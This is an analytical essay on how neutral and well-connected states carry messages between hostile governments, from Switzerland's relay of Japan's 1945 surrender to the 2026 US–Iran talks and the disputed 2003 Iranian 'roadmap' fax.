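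The mediators soon had to keep the two sides from fighting while they negotiated. Israel bombed Beirut on 7 June, Iran fired missiles at Israel, and the United States and Iran then exchanged strikes. On 11 June Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT" while a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stranded on the tarmac in Tehran. Qatar's emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, telephoned Trump and urged him to wait because a deal was close, and Trump called off the strikes.

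Israel bombed Beirut again on 14 June, the day Trump had set for the signing. Iran had called bombing Beirut a red line. After 17 hours of talks in Tehran, the Qataris were trying to persuade the Iranians that retaliation would only help the deal's opponents. Iran held back, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June.

The mediators also worked on the terms. Iran had wanted to postpone any discussion of its highly enriched uranium, but the mediators persuaded it to promise to dilute the stockpile in return for American promises on oil sanctions and frozen assets. Iran had demanded at least $500 billion in reparations but accepted $300 billion in pledged investments linked to a final deal, although it is unclear who would pay. The memorandum was meant to reopen the strait and end the American blockade of Iranian ports, and it gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate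 a final nuclear agreement.

This account depends on anonymous officials, three of them Pakistani, and a diplomat who had followed the talks. Officials of a mediating country have an interest in describing its role generously. However, the Swiss foreign ministry also credited Pakistan with the memorandum, "with the support of Qatar and other states" (FDFA, *Media Corner*, 2026).

### The talks at Bürgenstock

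The United States and Iran had planned to sign their memorandum in Switzerland on 19 June. According to FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026), both parties and both mediators had proposed the Bürgenstock, a mountain resort in central Switzerland. The two sides instead signed in France two days earlier. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to play role in Iran-US peace* (2026) places the signing in Évian, where the G7 held its summit that month. ANI's *Inside the Oval Office*, an Indian agency's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, places it at the Palace of Versailles.

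The resort was still to host the first talks on carrying out the memorandum. They were due on 19 June, but fighting in Lebanon delayed them by two days. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation and Ghalibaf the Iranian one. The Swiss ministry described itself as a "facilitator" that created the practical and diplomatic conditions for the meeting. This included sending soldiers to support the local police and temporarily closing the airspace. A company owned by the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, one of the mediators, took over the hotel in 2007, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

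The parties and mediators talked for 18 hours. The Iranians walked out briefly over what they considered an insulting message from Trump, though American and Iranian officials also drank coffee together during the breaks. Qatar and Pakistan then announced a roadmap to a final deal within 60 days and a high-level committee. Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran agree to 'roadmap' for final deal, mediators say* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran also agreed on a communication line "to avoid incidents" in the Strait of Hormuz. If it worked, the line would reduce the need for intermediaries in naval emergencies, when minutes count.

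Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, told Vance that the trust behind the meeting came in particular from the protecting-power mandate. The mandate may have helped, since both governments have dealt with Swiss diplomats for decades. But governments can meet in Switzerland without trusting it much, as Russia did at the Geneva talks in February. A secure, private hotel that the Qataris knew well might have been enough.

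### From the July strikes to December

The American and Iranian delegations soon stopped meeting face to face. On 30 June, after several days of renewed hostilities over the strait, they held separate talks with the mediators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The ceasefire collapsed a week later. On 6 July Trump's advisers told him that Iran had fired missiles and drones at commercial ships and hit three of them within hours. He revoked Iran's licence to sell oil and ordered air strikes, which hit more than 170 targets in two days. "To me, I think it's over," he said at the NATO summit in Ankara. Iran responded by attacking American installations in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan.

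An Iranian diplomat told the Wall Street Journal that the United States had broken the agreement first, by opening a shipping lane along the Omani coast without consulting Tehran. The American navy had guided more than 125 ships along that route over several weeks, mostly at night and with their tracking signals off. The memorandum guaranteed free navigation but did not settle who would manage the traffic, so each side could think it was keeping the agreement. Delivering messages more accurately could not have resolved that dispute. The communication line agreed at Bürgenstock might have helped, but ANI's account does not mention it, and it is unclear whether it ever operated.

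By 27 July neither side had reported an attack for three days, and Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restore the interim deal, according to Naharnet's *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026). Qatar had earlier refused to mediate under fire, but it was now mediating even though Iran had attacked an American installation on Qatari territory that month.

On 3 August Pierre-Alain Eltschinger, a spokesman for the Swiss foreign ministry, said it was in contact with all the countries involved and renewed its offer to provide good offices if they wished. He would not say whether talks might return to Bürgenstock or Geneva, according to RIA Novosti's *Швейцария поддерживает контакты с США и Ираном, сообщил МИД страны* (2026). Trump had just cancelled planned attacks and expected negotiations to resume that day. DW's *Can Pakistan still help end the US-Iran war?* (2026)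 reported that they were still stalled two weeks later.

American and Iranian officials also held talks at the UN General Assembly in September without ending the impasse, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). In the autumn Vance wrote to Iran about possibly resuming negotiations, and Qatar delivered the letter to Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In late October Trump played down a Vance letter, probably the same one, while threatening new strikes, according to The National's *Trump downplays Vance letter sent to Iran* (2026). After the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Trump told Vance that the administration did not need a deal, according to the Associated Press's *Vance and Rubio meet with Qatari PM as uncertainty mounts* (2026).

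In early December the blockade was still in place, and sporadic fighting had continued into late November. Qatar had given both sides a draft interim agreement, which Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) summarises from Associated Press reporting. Under the draft, the United States would end its blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would admit international inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman that Washington rejects, and nuclear talks would follow. Iran was studying the draft, and the White House had not commented.

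### Neutral couriers and well-connected ones

By the end of 2026 the United States had several ways to reach different parts of the Iranian leadership:

| Courier | Main contacts in Iran | Main contacts in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Foreign ministry | State Department |
| Pakistan | President, foreign minister, and a route to the supreme leader | Trump, through Munir |
| Qatar | Speaker of parliament, foreign minister, secretary of the security council | Trump, Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio |
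| United Arab Emirates | Commander of the Revolutionary Guards and his senior officers | Vance and White House envoys |

The Emirati channel is perhaps the most surprising, because Iran attacked the Emirates in May. Emirati officials talk to the Guards and tell Washington what they hear, but they do not actively mediate. Since August they have proposed several times that American officials meet the Guards directly, and the administration has declined, according to Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*.

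The Swiss channel ends at the foreign ministry. Reaching the Guards is an advantage because they were the ones firing at ships in 2026. Qatar and Pakistan could also ask Trump for favours. He held off from bombing after the emir called him, and extended a truce because Pakistan asked. A Swiss ambassador who made such requests would be acting as a mediator, and few people in Washington would have a strong reason to listen.

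But the same connections give these states a stake in what happens. Qatar and the Emirates want to avoid another war partly because Iranian missiles can hit them. This gives them a good reason to work for peace, but also a reason to make each side's position sound softer than it is. No public evidence shows that either has done so. Their connections also did not protect their work from interruption, as when Qatar was absent from March to mid-May. Switzerland was outside the range of the fighting, but its embassy in Tehran was within it.

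Using several couriers also risks giving Iran conflicting messages. On 3 December Vance met senior Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House, and Ravid's sources said he wanted to make sure both were giving Iran the same message. The meeting suggests he thought their versions could differ, though it may have been ordinary coordination. An Iranian official who hears two versions may well believe the one he prefers. Written notes sent through a single embassy would avoid much of this confusion, but they would reach fewer of the people who matter.

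### Has Switzerland become a reserve line?

Switzerland's role may have shrunk. In 2020 newspapers credited it with carrying the decisive messages of a crisis. In the Associated Press account of the 2026 negotiations, it has no part until the delegations need somewhere to meet. In December Ravid described Qatar, the Emirates and Pakistan as the routes to Tehran and did not mention the Swiss. The FDFA's *News overview*, the foreign ministry's list of feature articles, has no entry on American–Iranian talks between late June and early November, but it has one from October on Switzerland's mandates between Russia and Georgia.

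The Swiss may still have carried messages in 2026 that nobody has yet had a reason to reveal. They do not publish the messages they carry, and the public learned of the 2020 exchange only because officials on both sides chose to talk about it.

The more generous reading is that Switzerland is supposed to provide a reserve line. It did not negotiate the release of the hostages in 1981 or the outline of the nuclear deal in 2013, so leaving the main talks to Pakistan and Qatar was nothing new. By this standard, Switzerland should be judged on whether the line works when other routes fail, and a year when the parties had better routes doesn't count against it.

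This second reading is more convincing for the negotiations. For short messages in an emergency, Switzerland was only partly successful as a reserve line. Other routes failed in March 2026, when Oman and Qatar were under fire and the April truce was still weeks away. The Swiss line was officially open, but the last Swiss diplomat left Tehran on the twelfth day of the war. In 2025 the Swiss had left after a week. Evacuating them was reasonable, since few governments would ask diplomats to stay under bombardment to deliver letters. But it leaves the Swiss least able to deliver messages by hand during a war on Iran itself, when a reserve line would be most useful.

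Switzerland could reduce this weakness by agreeing in advance with both governments on who would receive messages if the embassy closed, what secure route the messages would take, and how the recipient would confirm them. Such an arrangement may already exist, but none of the three governments has described one publicly.

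## Messages carried under other mandates

Switzerland relayed Japan's surrender in August 1945 through the Japanese and American ministers in Bern, without using its own legation in Japan. Switzerland in Cuba, Sweden in North Korea and Qatar in Afghanistan later represented US interests under different conditions. The messages they carried were less dramatic, but these mandates better show what happens when one side will not listen or both prefer another channel.

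### Japan's offer of 10 August 1945

Japan had spent months looking for a mediator before it settled for a state that would only carry its messages. In May 1945 its Supreme Council for the Conduct of the War considered Switzerland, Sweden, China and the Vatican, but concluded that an approach through any of them would only produce the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, according to Wiley's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945*. Japanese attachés and bankers in Switzerland also met American intelligence officers there, without going through the Swiss government, but Tokyo never gave the attachés and bankers a clear answer. Japan then asked the Soviet Union for its good offices, but the Soviet Union declared war on Japan.

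By 10 August 1945, after two atomic bombs, the Japanese government was willing to accept the Potsdam Declaration, the surrender terms that the Allies had published on 26 July, if the emperor kept his position. It sent this offer through Switzerland to the United States and China, and through Sweden to Britain and the Soviet Union, according to the Swiss covering letter in *Final Days of the Pacific War*. Japan probably needed Sweden to reach Moscow. The Soviet Union had bluntly refused to establish relations with Switzerland the year before, according to Mertens in *Franz Fassbind, Walter Stucki und die Kapitulation Japans 1945*. It is less obvious why Japan also used Sweden to reach Britain, since Switzerland was Britain's protecting power in Japan.

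The two routes delivered different wordings of Japan's condition. Tokyo sent its telegram to Stockholm in Japanese, with an official English text to follow, so the Japanese legation there made its own translation for the Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, to pass on. NZETC's *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45* prints both versions. In the Stockholm translation, Japan understood that the Allies were not making "a request for change of sovereignty of His Majesty the Emperor". In the official text, the declaration "does not comprise any demand which prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty". The official condition is much wider, because an emperor could stay on the throne and still lose most of his powers. For a few hours, London and Moscow may have been considering a milder condition than Washington was.

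It did little harm, partly because Japan's news agency, Domei, had broadcast the offer to the world. *Only Reservation Concerns Emperor's Sovereignty*, a New Zealand newspaper's copy of the broadcast in Papers Past, has the official wording except for "compromise" in place of "comprise".

Radio was also much faster than the diplomats. Undén asked his British and Soviet visitors for the utmost secrecy, but radio and sirens in North Carolina announced the offer at 8 a.m. that day, The Star (1945) reported. A telegram from the American minister in Stockholm reached Washington at 11:45 a.m., and one from the minister in Bern at 5:29 p.m., according to the U.S. State Department's *The surrender of Japan*. President Truman wrote in his diary, now at the Truman Library (1945), that he discussed the offer over lunch and that it had come in "a couple of hours earlier", so he almost certainly knew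 of it before the Bern telegram arrived. American codebreakers were also reading Japanese diplomatic cables, including some from the legation in Bern, and may have given him the text.

### The American reply

Secretary of State James Byrnes answered on 11 August in a letter to Max Grässli, the Swiss chargé d'affaires in Washington (reprinted in PBS's *Negotiating the Surrender*). He neither accepted nor rejected Japan's condition, but wrote that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied supreme commander. At 10:46 a.m., just after a colleague had left the letter with Grässli, a State Department official telephoned to ask that Switzerland tell Japan to answer promptly (Matthews, in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*).

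Mertens found the following times in the Swiss Federal Archives. The reply reached Bern at 9:05 p.m. Swiss time, about five hours after the Americans had handed it over. The Swiss showed it to the Japanese minister, Shunichi Kase, twenty minutes later, and he sent it to Tokyo before midnight. The Japanese radio station asked for a repeat and confirmed at 9:35 the next morning, Swiss time, that it had a good copy.

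The Japanese government could have learned the contents about sixteen hours earlier. The US Office of War Information had been broadcasting the substance of both notes since noon on 11 August in Washington, which was 1 a.m. on 12 August in Tokyo.

Everyone in the Japanese government could already discuss the broadcast version of the reply, but only the slower official text required an answer. The vice foreign minister, Shunichi Matsumoto, told the telegraph office to date the official cable as if it had arrived on the morning of Monday 13 August. This gave the ministers who wanted peace an extra night to win over waverers before the cabinet had to deal with it. Domei reported that the text had arrived on Monday, which the Swiss records contradict.

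The Japanese government had not told its people about the offer. Byrnes, in *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, called shortwave radio "an inadequate means" of reaching them and asked for a leaflet raid. American aircraft dropped leaflets over Japanese cities on 13 and 14 August. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, saw one on the morning of the 14th and feared that the army would revolt once soldiers read it. He went to the emperor, who met his government that morning and decided to accept. The leaflets probably hurried Japan's decision more than the request for a prompt answer that Grässli passed on.

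### The false alarm of 14 August

At 1:49 a.m. Washington time on 14 August 1945, the Japanese news agency Domei announced that an imperial message accepting the Potsdam Declaration was "forthcoming soon". *America at war! (1941-1945)*, an online collection of wartime documents and press reports, documents the confusion that followed.

That morning a Swiss radio station received coded cables for the Japanese legation. Walter Stucki, the senior official in the Swiss foreign ministry, telephoned the news to the American minister, Leland Harrison. Swiss radio announced that Japan had accepted, according to Papers Past's *Swiss Radio Reports Acceptance of Allied Note*. At 9:52 a.m. the White House press secretary, Charles Ross, told reporters that the Japanese reply had reached Bern and that he expected the surrender note that day. But at 10:59 a.m. the Swiss legation in Washington received an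 urgent correction. The cables did not contain "the answer awaited by the whole world". The legation took about an hour to tell the State Department, and Ross then had to tell the reporters.

Stucki had said nothing false. He knew that coded cables had come in, but only the Japanese legation could read them, and other people guessed at their contents. On the current channel to Tehran, the Swiss can read the messages they carry, which makes this mistake less likely.

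The real answer arrived that evening. Most of the times come from Mertens, and all are Swiss:

- At 6:50 p.m. Kase telephoned Stucki to tell him that the answer had come and that his staff still had to decode it.
- At 8:10 p.m. Kase handed over the English text.
- At 8:25 p.m. Stucki gave it to Harrison.
- At 9:12 p.m. the Swiss began sending it by radio to their legation in Washington.
- At 9:22 p.m. the station in New York had all of it.

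The Japanese legation therefore needed about eighty minutes to decode the message, and the Swiss needed seventy-two minutes to get it from Kase to New York. Dodis' *Übergabe der japanischen Antwort zur Potsdamer Deklaration* (1997) prints the text that Bern sent, which matches the American copy of Grässli's note apart from capital letters. Truman read that note aloud to reporters at 7 p.m., according to a transcript at the Truman Library. The text had reached New York roughly three hours earlier. Some of the delay was probably deliberate, because the four Allied governments wanted to announce the news together.

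### What the slower notes were good for

The official acceptance became public seventeen hours after the Domei flash. In the meantime, American aircraft kept bombing Japan, the Red Army advanced in Manchuria, and Japanese suicide pilots attacked the American fleet. Truman announced a halt to offensive action only once he had the note. He had good reason to wait, since a news agency's promise of a message "soon" was not binding on anyone. In the note, the emperor agreed to order all Japanese forces to stop fighting and surrender their weapons.

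Switzerland relayed one more message that day, in which the United States told Japan to send emissaries to General Douglas MacArthur. Within days MacArthur's headquarters and Tokyo were communicating directly by radio and had much less need of an intermediary.

The Swiss soon publicized their part. Franz Fassbind, a Swiss writer, turned the episode into a radio feature and let Stucki check the script, which presents Stucki as a man chosen to mediate between enemies. Mertens reads the feature as an attempt to repair Switzerland's reputation with the Allies after its wartime trade with Germany. He confirms most of Fassbind's times, but Stucki only carried messages, and Sweden was also carrying the first offer.

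The Swiss mandate worked badly inside Japan. Kaufmann (2025), in *Wie ein Schweizer Diplomat den Zweiten Weltkrieg in Japan erlebte*, describes how the Swiss minister, Camille Gorgé, moved his legation from Tokyo to the mountains in August 1944, where the Japanese secret service watched it. Gorgé's staff visited only 11,300 of the 36,000 prisoners of war in Japan, according to *The Minister in Switzerland (Harrison) to the Secretary of State*. Domei at first credited Gorgé's legation with delivering the American reply, and the Swiss had to explain that Kase had received it in Bern. Gorgé needed Japan's co-operation for every visit to prisoners, while Stucki could pass on the notes as long as the two governments wanted to exchange them.

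### Cuba, 1961–2015

Switzerland began representing the United States in Havana in January 1961, after Washington broke off relations with Fidel Castro's government. Czechoslovakia represented Cuba in Washington. The Swiss in Havana carried urgent messages, including one that reached Castro within an hour during the 1962 missile crisis, and also did some negotiating.

The best example began on 28 September 1965, when Castro announced that Cubans with relatives in the United States could leave by boat from the port of Camarioca. President Lyndon Johnson replied in a speech on 3 October that the United States would take them in, and that he was asking the State Department to seek Cuba's agreement through the Swiss. The Swiss ambassador, Emil Stadelhofer, then worked out the terms with the Cuban foreign ministry. On 6 November they exchanged notes that set up an airlift for 3,000 to 4,000 people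 a month, with close relatives first. The airlift ran until 1973 and brought more than a quarter of a million Cubans to Florida.

The negotiation took less than six weeks, partly because both leaders had already committed themselves in public and Stadelhofer had only the practical terms to settle. In February 1973 the two governments used their protecting powers again to reach an agreement on punishing or returning hijackers. Castro cancelled it in 1976 after blaming the United States for a bomb that destroyed a Cuban airliner.

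The American mandate lasted 54 years, but the Swiss were essential as couriers only for the first sixteen. In September 1977 the United States and Cuba opened interests sections staffed by their own diplomats, and the Americans in Havana could then take messages to the Cuban foreign ministry themselves. Switzerland took over the protection of Cuba's section in Washington in 1991, which made it the formal intermediary in both capitals, though the two governments mostly dealt with each other directly.

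The United States had bypassed the Swiss even when it had no diplomats in Havana. On 27 October 1962, probably the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American officials drafted a message urging Castro to break with Moscow and get rid of the Soviet missiles. They asked Brazil to deliver it as if it were Brazil's own idea. Switzerland was a poor choice for this because everyone knew it represented the United States. The Brazilian envoy reached Havana on 29 October, the day after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, so nobody found out whether hiding the message's American origin would have helped.

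The two governments also restored relations without much Swiss help. From June 2013 two White House aides, Ben Rhodes and Ricardo Zúñiga, met secretly with Alejandro Castro, the son of President Raúl Castro, mostly in Canada. Pope Francis wrote to both presidents, and the Vatican hosted a meeting near the end. The presidents announced the result on 17 December 2014, and the Swiss mandates ended when the embassies reopened the following July. The two sides already had an official channel through their diplomats in each other's capitals, but they seem to have wanted to use negotiators close to the presidents and to let as few other people as possible know about the talks.

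### Sweden in North Korea

The United States and North Korea have never had diplomatic relations. Sweden opened an embassy in Pyongyang in 1975 and has looked after American interests there since 1995. Most of this work is consular, and the most important part is asking to see Americans in prison.

North Korea decides whether Swedish diplomats can visit American prisoners. It arrested Otto Warmbier, an American student, in January 2016 and later sentenced him to fifteen years' hard labour for trying to steal a propaganda poster. Swedish diplomats saw him on 2 March 2016, two weeks before the sentence. They kept asking to see him again but never did. In May 2017 Joseph Yun, the American envoy for North Korea, met North Korean officials in Oslo, who agreed to let the Swedes visit the American prisoners. On 6 June North Korean diplomats at the United Nations told Yun in New York that Warmbier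 was in a coma, which had by then lasted more than a year. Yun went to Pyongyang with a medical team and brought him home on 13 June. Warmbier died six days later.

Sweden was hardly to blame for not getting this news earlier, since North Korea was hiding Warmbier. But Washington might have mistaken fifteen months without access for ordinary obstruction. When North Korea finally wanted to talk about him, it used its own diplomats in New York, perhaps because it wanted a quick solution and Yun could arrange one.

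Sweden played a larger part in the case of Travis King, an American soldier who ran across the border from South Korea on 18 July 2023. Its last diplomats had left Pyongyang in August 2020, when North Korea closed its borders because of the pandemic, so none could visit him. Sweden still dealt with the North Koreans on Washington's behalf. After North Korea decided to expel King, Swedish officials collected him in North Korea and took him to the Chinese border, where American officials were waiting. He had been in North Korea for 71 days. A protecting power without resident diplomats can evidently still arrange a hand-over, at least when the host wants the prisoner to leave.

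In September 2024, North Korea let Swedish diplomats return before those of any other Western country, although Sweden had joined NATO that March. North Korea treats the United States as its main enemy, but it may have valued a familiar embassy more than it minded the alliance. This single decision does not prove that North Korea would accept a NATO member as a new protecting power.

The United States has usually preferred to exchange political messages with North Korea through the direct contact in New York or through other governments. In March 2018 South Korean officials brought Trump Kim Jong Un's invitation to meet. Sweden hosted American and North Korean negotiators in January and October 2019, and the October talks broke down within a day.

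North Korea can ignore or refuse a message sent by any of these routes. In March 2021 Choe Son Hui, then first vice foreign minister, said that the Americans had tried to make contact by email, by telephone and through a third country, and that her government would not respond. In June 2025 North Korean diplomats in New York reportedly refused to accept a letter from Trump to Kim.

### Qatar in Afghanistan

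The United States closed its embassy in Kabul in August 2021, when the Taliban took power. On 12 November Qatar agreed to become the protecting power for the United States there (Lee, *Qatar agrees to represent U.S. interests in Afghanistan*, 2021). Qatar would open a US interests section in its own Kabul embassy, help American citizens and guard the empty American buildings, according to the Associated Press (2021). A second agreement covered travel by Afghans with US special immigrant visas (Qatar Government Communications Office, *The Fourth Annual Qatar-US Strategic Dialogue*, 2021).

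Qatar was acceptable as an intermediary because it was close to both the United States and the Taliban, whereas Switzerland usually claims to keep its distance from both sides. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the Middle East, and the United States made it a "major non-NATO ally" in 2022. It had also hosted the Taliban's only official office abroad and played a key part in the talks behind the American withdrawal agreement of 2020, according to The Fiji Times' *Blinken says Qatar to act as U.S. diplomatic representative in Afghanistan*. Taliban negotiators had lived in Doha for years and knew the Qatari officials well.

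The Taliban did not sign the agreement, but Qatar could not have run an American section in Kabul if they had not tolerated it. The United States did not recognise their government, just as it did not recognise Maduro's when it asked Venezuela to accept the Swiss. The Taliban had more to gain than Maduro, because they wanted recognition and access to frozen Afghan money, and the Qatari office kept them in touch with the government that could grant both.

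Neither government has published messages carried under this mandate, like those of 1945, so the best evidence is the release of American prisoners. In January 2025, with Qatar's help, the Taliban freed two Americans, Ryan Corbett and William McKenty, in exchange for an Afghan serving a life sentence in the United States. Corbett had been in custody since August 2022. In March 2025 Qatar helped free George Glezmann, an airline mechanic whom the Taliban had held for more than two years. An American envoy, Adam Boehler, went to Kabul to collect him, and they left on a Qatari aircraft.

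In these cases, the mandate's effect is hard to separate from that of Qatar's other work. American and Taliban officials also met directly in Doha, starting a month before the agreement. Qatar might have obtained the same releases as a mediator, without being a protecting power. But the mandate gave Qatar a standing reason to raise an American's case in Kabul, which is useful when a prisoner is not important enough for a special envoy.

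### The four cases compared

The speeds in the table are not strictly comparable, because the 1945 figures cover only the delivery of a text, while most of the others include the time the governments took to agree.

| Case | Courier's relationship to the parties | What it carried | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Switzerland and Sweden were neutral, and both enemies had ministers in Bern | Surrender offer, American reply and acceptance | 72 minutes from Kase to New York for the acceptance; overnight from Bern to Tokyo for the reply | Japan surrendered; radio had brought the news hours earlier |
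| Cuba, 1961–2015 | Switzerland was neutral and represented the United States, and from 1991 Cuba too | Crisis messages and the terms of the 1965 airlift | Within an hour in 1962; under six weeks in 1965 | The airlift ran until 1973; others handled the restoration of relations |
| North Korea, since 1995 | Sweden was non-aligned and joined NATO in 2024 | Requests to see prisoners, and arrangements for King's release | No access to Warmbier for fifteen months; 71 days for King | King came home safely; news of Warmbier's coma came through New York |
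| Afghanistan, since 2021 | Qatar hosts an American base and hosted the Taliban's office | Consular business and contacts about prisoners | More than two years for Corbett and Glezmann | The Taliban freed several Americans, with Qatar also acting as mediator |

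## How a courier can alter or leak a message

Philippe Welti, the former Swiss ambassador in Tehran, told Swissinfo that a channel between enemies must work at every hour and be completely confidential. He said the courier must also be "completely unbiased and loyal to the message", which he explained as "Nothing of me should be in the message."

Governments find it much harder to tell whether a courier has slanted a message or let somebody else read it than to see that an embassy has closed and messages may not be getting through. Neither government can watch what happens to the text while the Swiss have it.

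### Fidelity and authentication

Fidelity means that the recipient gets what the sender sent, with nothing added, removed or changed in tone or emphasis. Authentication means that the recipient has proof that the message comes from the authority named as its sender. A courier can deliver a text word for word to someone who has good reason to think it a forgery, because fidelity depends on what the courier does, while authentication depends on what the recipient can find out.

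A courier can mislead the recipient about who sent a message or what it says. In 1962 the United States asked Brazil to pass off an American message to Fidel Castro as Brazil's own. Even if Brazil had repeated every word correctly, Castro would have been wrong about who sent it. In August 1945, nobody in London doubted that the surrender offer came from Japan, but the Stockholm translation had softened its condition.

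A courier can also make an innocent mistake. In its English press release of 6 July 2025 on the reopening of the Tehran embassy, the FDFA wrote that Switzerland represents "Iran's interests" for the United States, when it actually represents US interests in Iran. This presumably misled nobody, but a similar mistake in a note about which side should hold fire could do serious damage.

Authentication is harder in diplomacy than in ordinary correspondence because a government consists of many people. The recipient may know which official handed over a text without knowing whether anyone had authorised it. This was the main difficulty with a fax that Welti's predecessor, Tim Guldimann, sent to Washington in 2003.

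### The roadmap of May 2003

Guldimann was ambassador in Tehran from 1999 to 2004, according to Leybold-Johnson in *Solution to Iran crisis “likely to take time”*. On 4 May 2003, weeks after American troops took Baghdad, he faxed the State Department a cover letter and a one-page "Roadmap" for settling the main disputes between the United States and Iran. The researcher Trita Parsi told The American Prospect that Iranian security officials feared the Bush administration would attack Iran next.

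The text in *Iran’s ‘Golden Offer’ of 2003* (2020) sets out what each side wanted:

| Subject | Iranian aims | American aims |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Full access to peaceful nuclear, biological and chemical technology | Full transparency about weapons of mass destruction, and full cooperation with UN nuclear inspectors |
| Terrorism | Action against the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group | Action against al-Qaeda members in Iran, and an exchange of information |
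| Iraq | Representative government, support for Iran's claims to reparations, and respect for its religious links | Use of Iranian influence to support stability and a non-religious government |
| The region | Recognition of Iran's "legitimate security interests" | An end to material support for Palestinian armed groups, action on Hezbollah, and acceptance of the Arab League's two-state plan |
| Relations | An end to sanctions and American hostility | None listed |

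In *Iran Proposal to U.S. Offered Peace with Israel* (2006), the journalist Gareth Porter described the American aims as Iranian concessions, writing that Iran had offered to accept peace with Israel. In the document itself, Iran "agrees that the US puts the following aims on the agenda", and the United States does the same for Iran's aims. Under this wording, Iran would discuss the American aims without having agreed to meet them.

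The document then proposes a procedure:

1. The two governments tell each other that they accept the procedure.
2. They simultaneously publish matching statements that they have always been ready for "direct and authoritative talks".
3. They hold a first direct meeting, "for instance in Paris", and agree on some early steps. Iran would make a general statement in favour of a peaceful solution in the Middle East, for example, and the United States would state that Iran did not belong to the "axis of evil".
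4. Three working groups draw up detailed plans on disarmament, regional security and economic cooperation.

Even the published copies differ. In one, Hezbollah is to become "a more political organization", while Porter quotes "a mere political organization". "Mere" implies that Hezbollah would give up its weapons, while "more" is much vaguer. Porter's reading is probably right, because the transcription with "more" has other scanning errors.

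### Who wrote it?

Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post obtained Guldimann's cover letter in 2007. According to Kessler's article, as quoted in The Washington Note's *More on the Provenance of the Spring 2003 Iran Proposal*, Guldimann told Washington in the letter that Iran's Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, President Mohammad Khatami and Foreign Minister Kamal Kharrazi had reviewed and approved the roadmap. He added his "clear impression" that the regime had a strong will to tackle its problem with the United States.

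Flynt Leverett, who worked on the Middle East at the National Security Council, told Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax* that Guldimann's source was a senior Iranian foreign ministry official, who had assured him that all the main centres of power had discussed the text.

Michael Rubin, who worked on Iran at the Pentagon in 2003, used the same letter to argue the opposite in Middle East Forum's *The Guldimann Memorandum*. According to Rubin, Guldimann wrote in the letter that he had developed the roadmap in conversation with Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador in Paris and the foreign minister's nephew. Guldimann also reported that Iran's leaders agreed with 85 to 90 per cent of the text, but he did not know which parts they rejected. This figure is consistent with the letter's claim of approval if the leaders had approved the text only as a basis for talks.

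There are at least five versions of who wrote the roadmap:

- Porter names Sadegh Kharrazi as the author.
- Barbara Slavin, an American journalist who wrote a book on the subject, says that Kharrazi wrote it with Guldimann and that Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, edited it.
- Rubin calls it Guldimann's own proposal, which Kharrazi passed around in Tehran.
- Hossein Shariatmadari, editor of the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan, told Frontline that he was "a bit suspicious" that Guldimann had written it himself.
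- An Iranian source told the blog Iran Nuclear Watch, for *US Burned Its Own Offering to Iran* (2007), that the Americans had sent an unofficial offer in April 2003 and that Iran had simply rewritten it.

The text reads as if someone working between the two sides wrote it. It treats them almost symmetrically, and its draft public statement includes the alternatives "with the US/with Iran" so that either government could use it. But an Iranian diplomat who wanted American agreement might have written it the same way. Paris would have been a convenient meeting place for Kharrazi, who was posted there.

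Parsi, who thinks Washington missed a real opportunity, interviewed senior Iranian security officials in 2004. They told him that Khamenei had been "directly involved". Gary Sick, a former White House aide on Iran, spoke to people who said they had drafted the document, revised it twice and shown it to all the key leaders. These witnesses were closer to the events than Rubin was, but they had an interest in showing that Iran had offered peace and the United States had ignored it.

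Mohammad Ali Abtahi, an Iranian vice president at the time, told Frontline that it was unclear whether all levels of the leadership had agreed to the roadmap. Shariatmadari, a newspaper editor, was certain that neither Khamenei nor the Supreme National Security Council had approved it. But he could easily have been unaware of a secret approach to Washington, and he had political reasons to deny it.

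Rubin also argues against an Iranian origin on the grounds that the document had no signature or official letterhead, and that governments do not send proposals with which they partly disagree. He says Iran did not need Guldimann, because American and Iranian diplomats were already meeting in Geneva. In Middle East Forum's *About that 2003 Iran ‘Grand Bargain’*, Rubin adds that the Swiss foreign ministry refused to support Guldimann's account, and that Zarif denied the Iranian origin in an e-mail to Parsi.

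The missing signature is weak evidence. Vali Nasr, a scholar of the region, told Frontline that the Iranian reformists were taking a huge risk and would not have wanted to expose themselves without some assurance of an answer. A plain, unsigned sheet was easier to disown. Zarif's e-mail is not much stronger evidence, since he too might have wanted to disown the paper. Rubin had himself accused Zarif of lying in 2007.

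Rubin's point about partial agreement is stronger. If Iran's leaders rejected 10 or 15 per cent of a one-page text, the text was not their offer, and the part they rejected might have covered Israel or nuclear inspections. Most likely, Kharrazi and Guldimann worked on the roadmap together, and senior Iranians were willing to see what Washington would do with it. Khamenei may well have been among them, but the evidence for this is all second-hand.

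### How Washington treated the fax

Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, favoured talking to Iran but did not trust the fax. He told Frontline that Guldimann was so eager to improve relations that officials had begun to wonder "where the Iranian message ended and the Swiss message may begin". They thought Guldimann had probably "added a little bit to it". The fax also did not match what senior Iranian intelligence officials were telling Americans face to face.

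Like Lang with his "personal remark" in 1980, Guldimann kept his opinions separate by putting them in the cover letter. But if he also helped write the roadmap, the Americans could not tell which lines were his.

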